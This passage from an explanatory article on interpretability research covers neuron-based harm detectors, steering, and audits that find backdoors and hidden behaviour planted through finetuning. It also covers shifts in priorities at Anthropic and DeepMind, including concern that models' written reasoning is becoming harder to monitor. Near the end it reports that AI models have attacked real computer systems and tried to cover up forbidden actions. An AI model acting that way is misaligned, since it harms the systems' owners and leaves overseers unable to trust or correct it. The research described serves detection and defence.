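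The design can produce clear connections, but a few examples don't show that such connections are typical. The evidence also comes from inside the company, and the person who conceived the architecture devised and ran the experiments on connections. An outside group could choose connections at random, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did with weights, and count how many have a short description that holds on new text.

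### Using the neurons of a dense model

Designers of readable models also have to compete with what people can do with unmodified dense models. Shone and Dunlap tested this by using MLP neurons in open models to detect harmful text, steer behaviour and find hidden faults.

A detector uses neurons whose strongest activations come from relevant passages and whose outputs promote relevant words. Either an AI agent based on Claude or a simple similarity search chooses these neurons, using passages, automatic descriptions and J-lens labels. Nobody has to collect examples of harmful and harmless text or train anything new.

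These detectors generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore probably the better choice for someone who already has good examples. Neurons are more useful for detecting a new kind of harm before anyone has collected examples, or when the user wants to know what triggered the detector.

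Neurons also worked well for steering. Adding a neuron's output vector directly to the residual stream pushes the model towards the neuron's concept, and Shone and Dunlap found that this worked about as well as steering methods that need training. An ordinary model already uses its neurons' outputs, which is the same property that Guide Labs argues makes its concept directions better for steering.

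The audits are closer to the problem people most want interpretability to solve. Researchers had deliberately given some models hidden behaviour through extra training (finetuning). Some had a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger. Others had learned to behave badly in general from a narrow set of bad examples, or had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron before finetuning, and the differences helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

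This works partly because finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had, so a label from the original model can still help explain the altered one. However, the method needs a clean copy of the model from before the change, and no such copy exists if the fault developed during the original training. The tests used deliberately planted faults.

### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

None of these uses requires a complete explanation of the network, and two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from seeking one. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team, which includes Neel Nanda and Lewis Smith, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could try to solve directly, using experiments to measure progress.

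Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Its main aim had been to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team now favours research likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also studies models at other levels of description, without first breaking them into parts.

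Anthropic wants tools that inspect activations directly, partly because written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, people who check only the text will miss more of it.

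Another reason for this work is to investigate what has already gone wrong. AI models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which part of its situation drove the decision. The team also wants to predict how training will affect a model's later behaviour.

This is a change in what the team considers urgent, so it is weak evidence about whether full decomposition is possible, but it is relevant to how useful a traceable path is in practice. An investigator looking into one serious incident can spend hours tracing a circuit. A monitor has to check every response, so a few neurons or a trained classifier may be more useful there than a complete path that takes hours to read.
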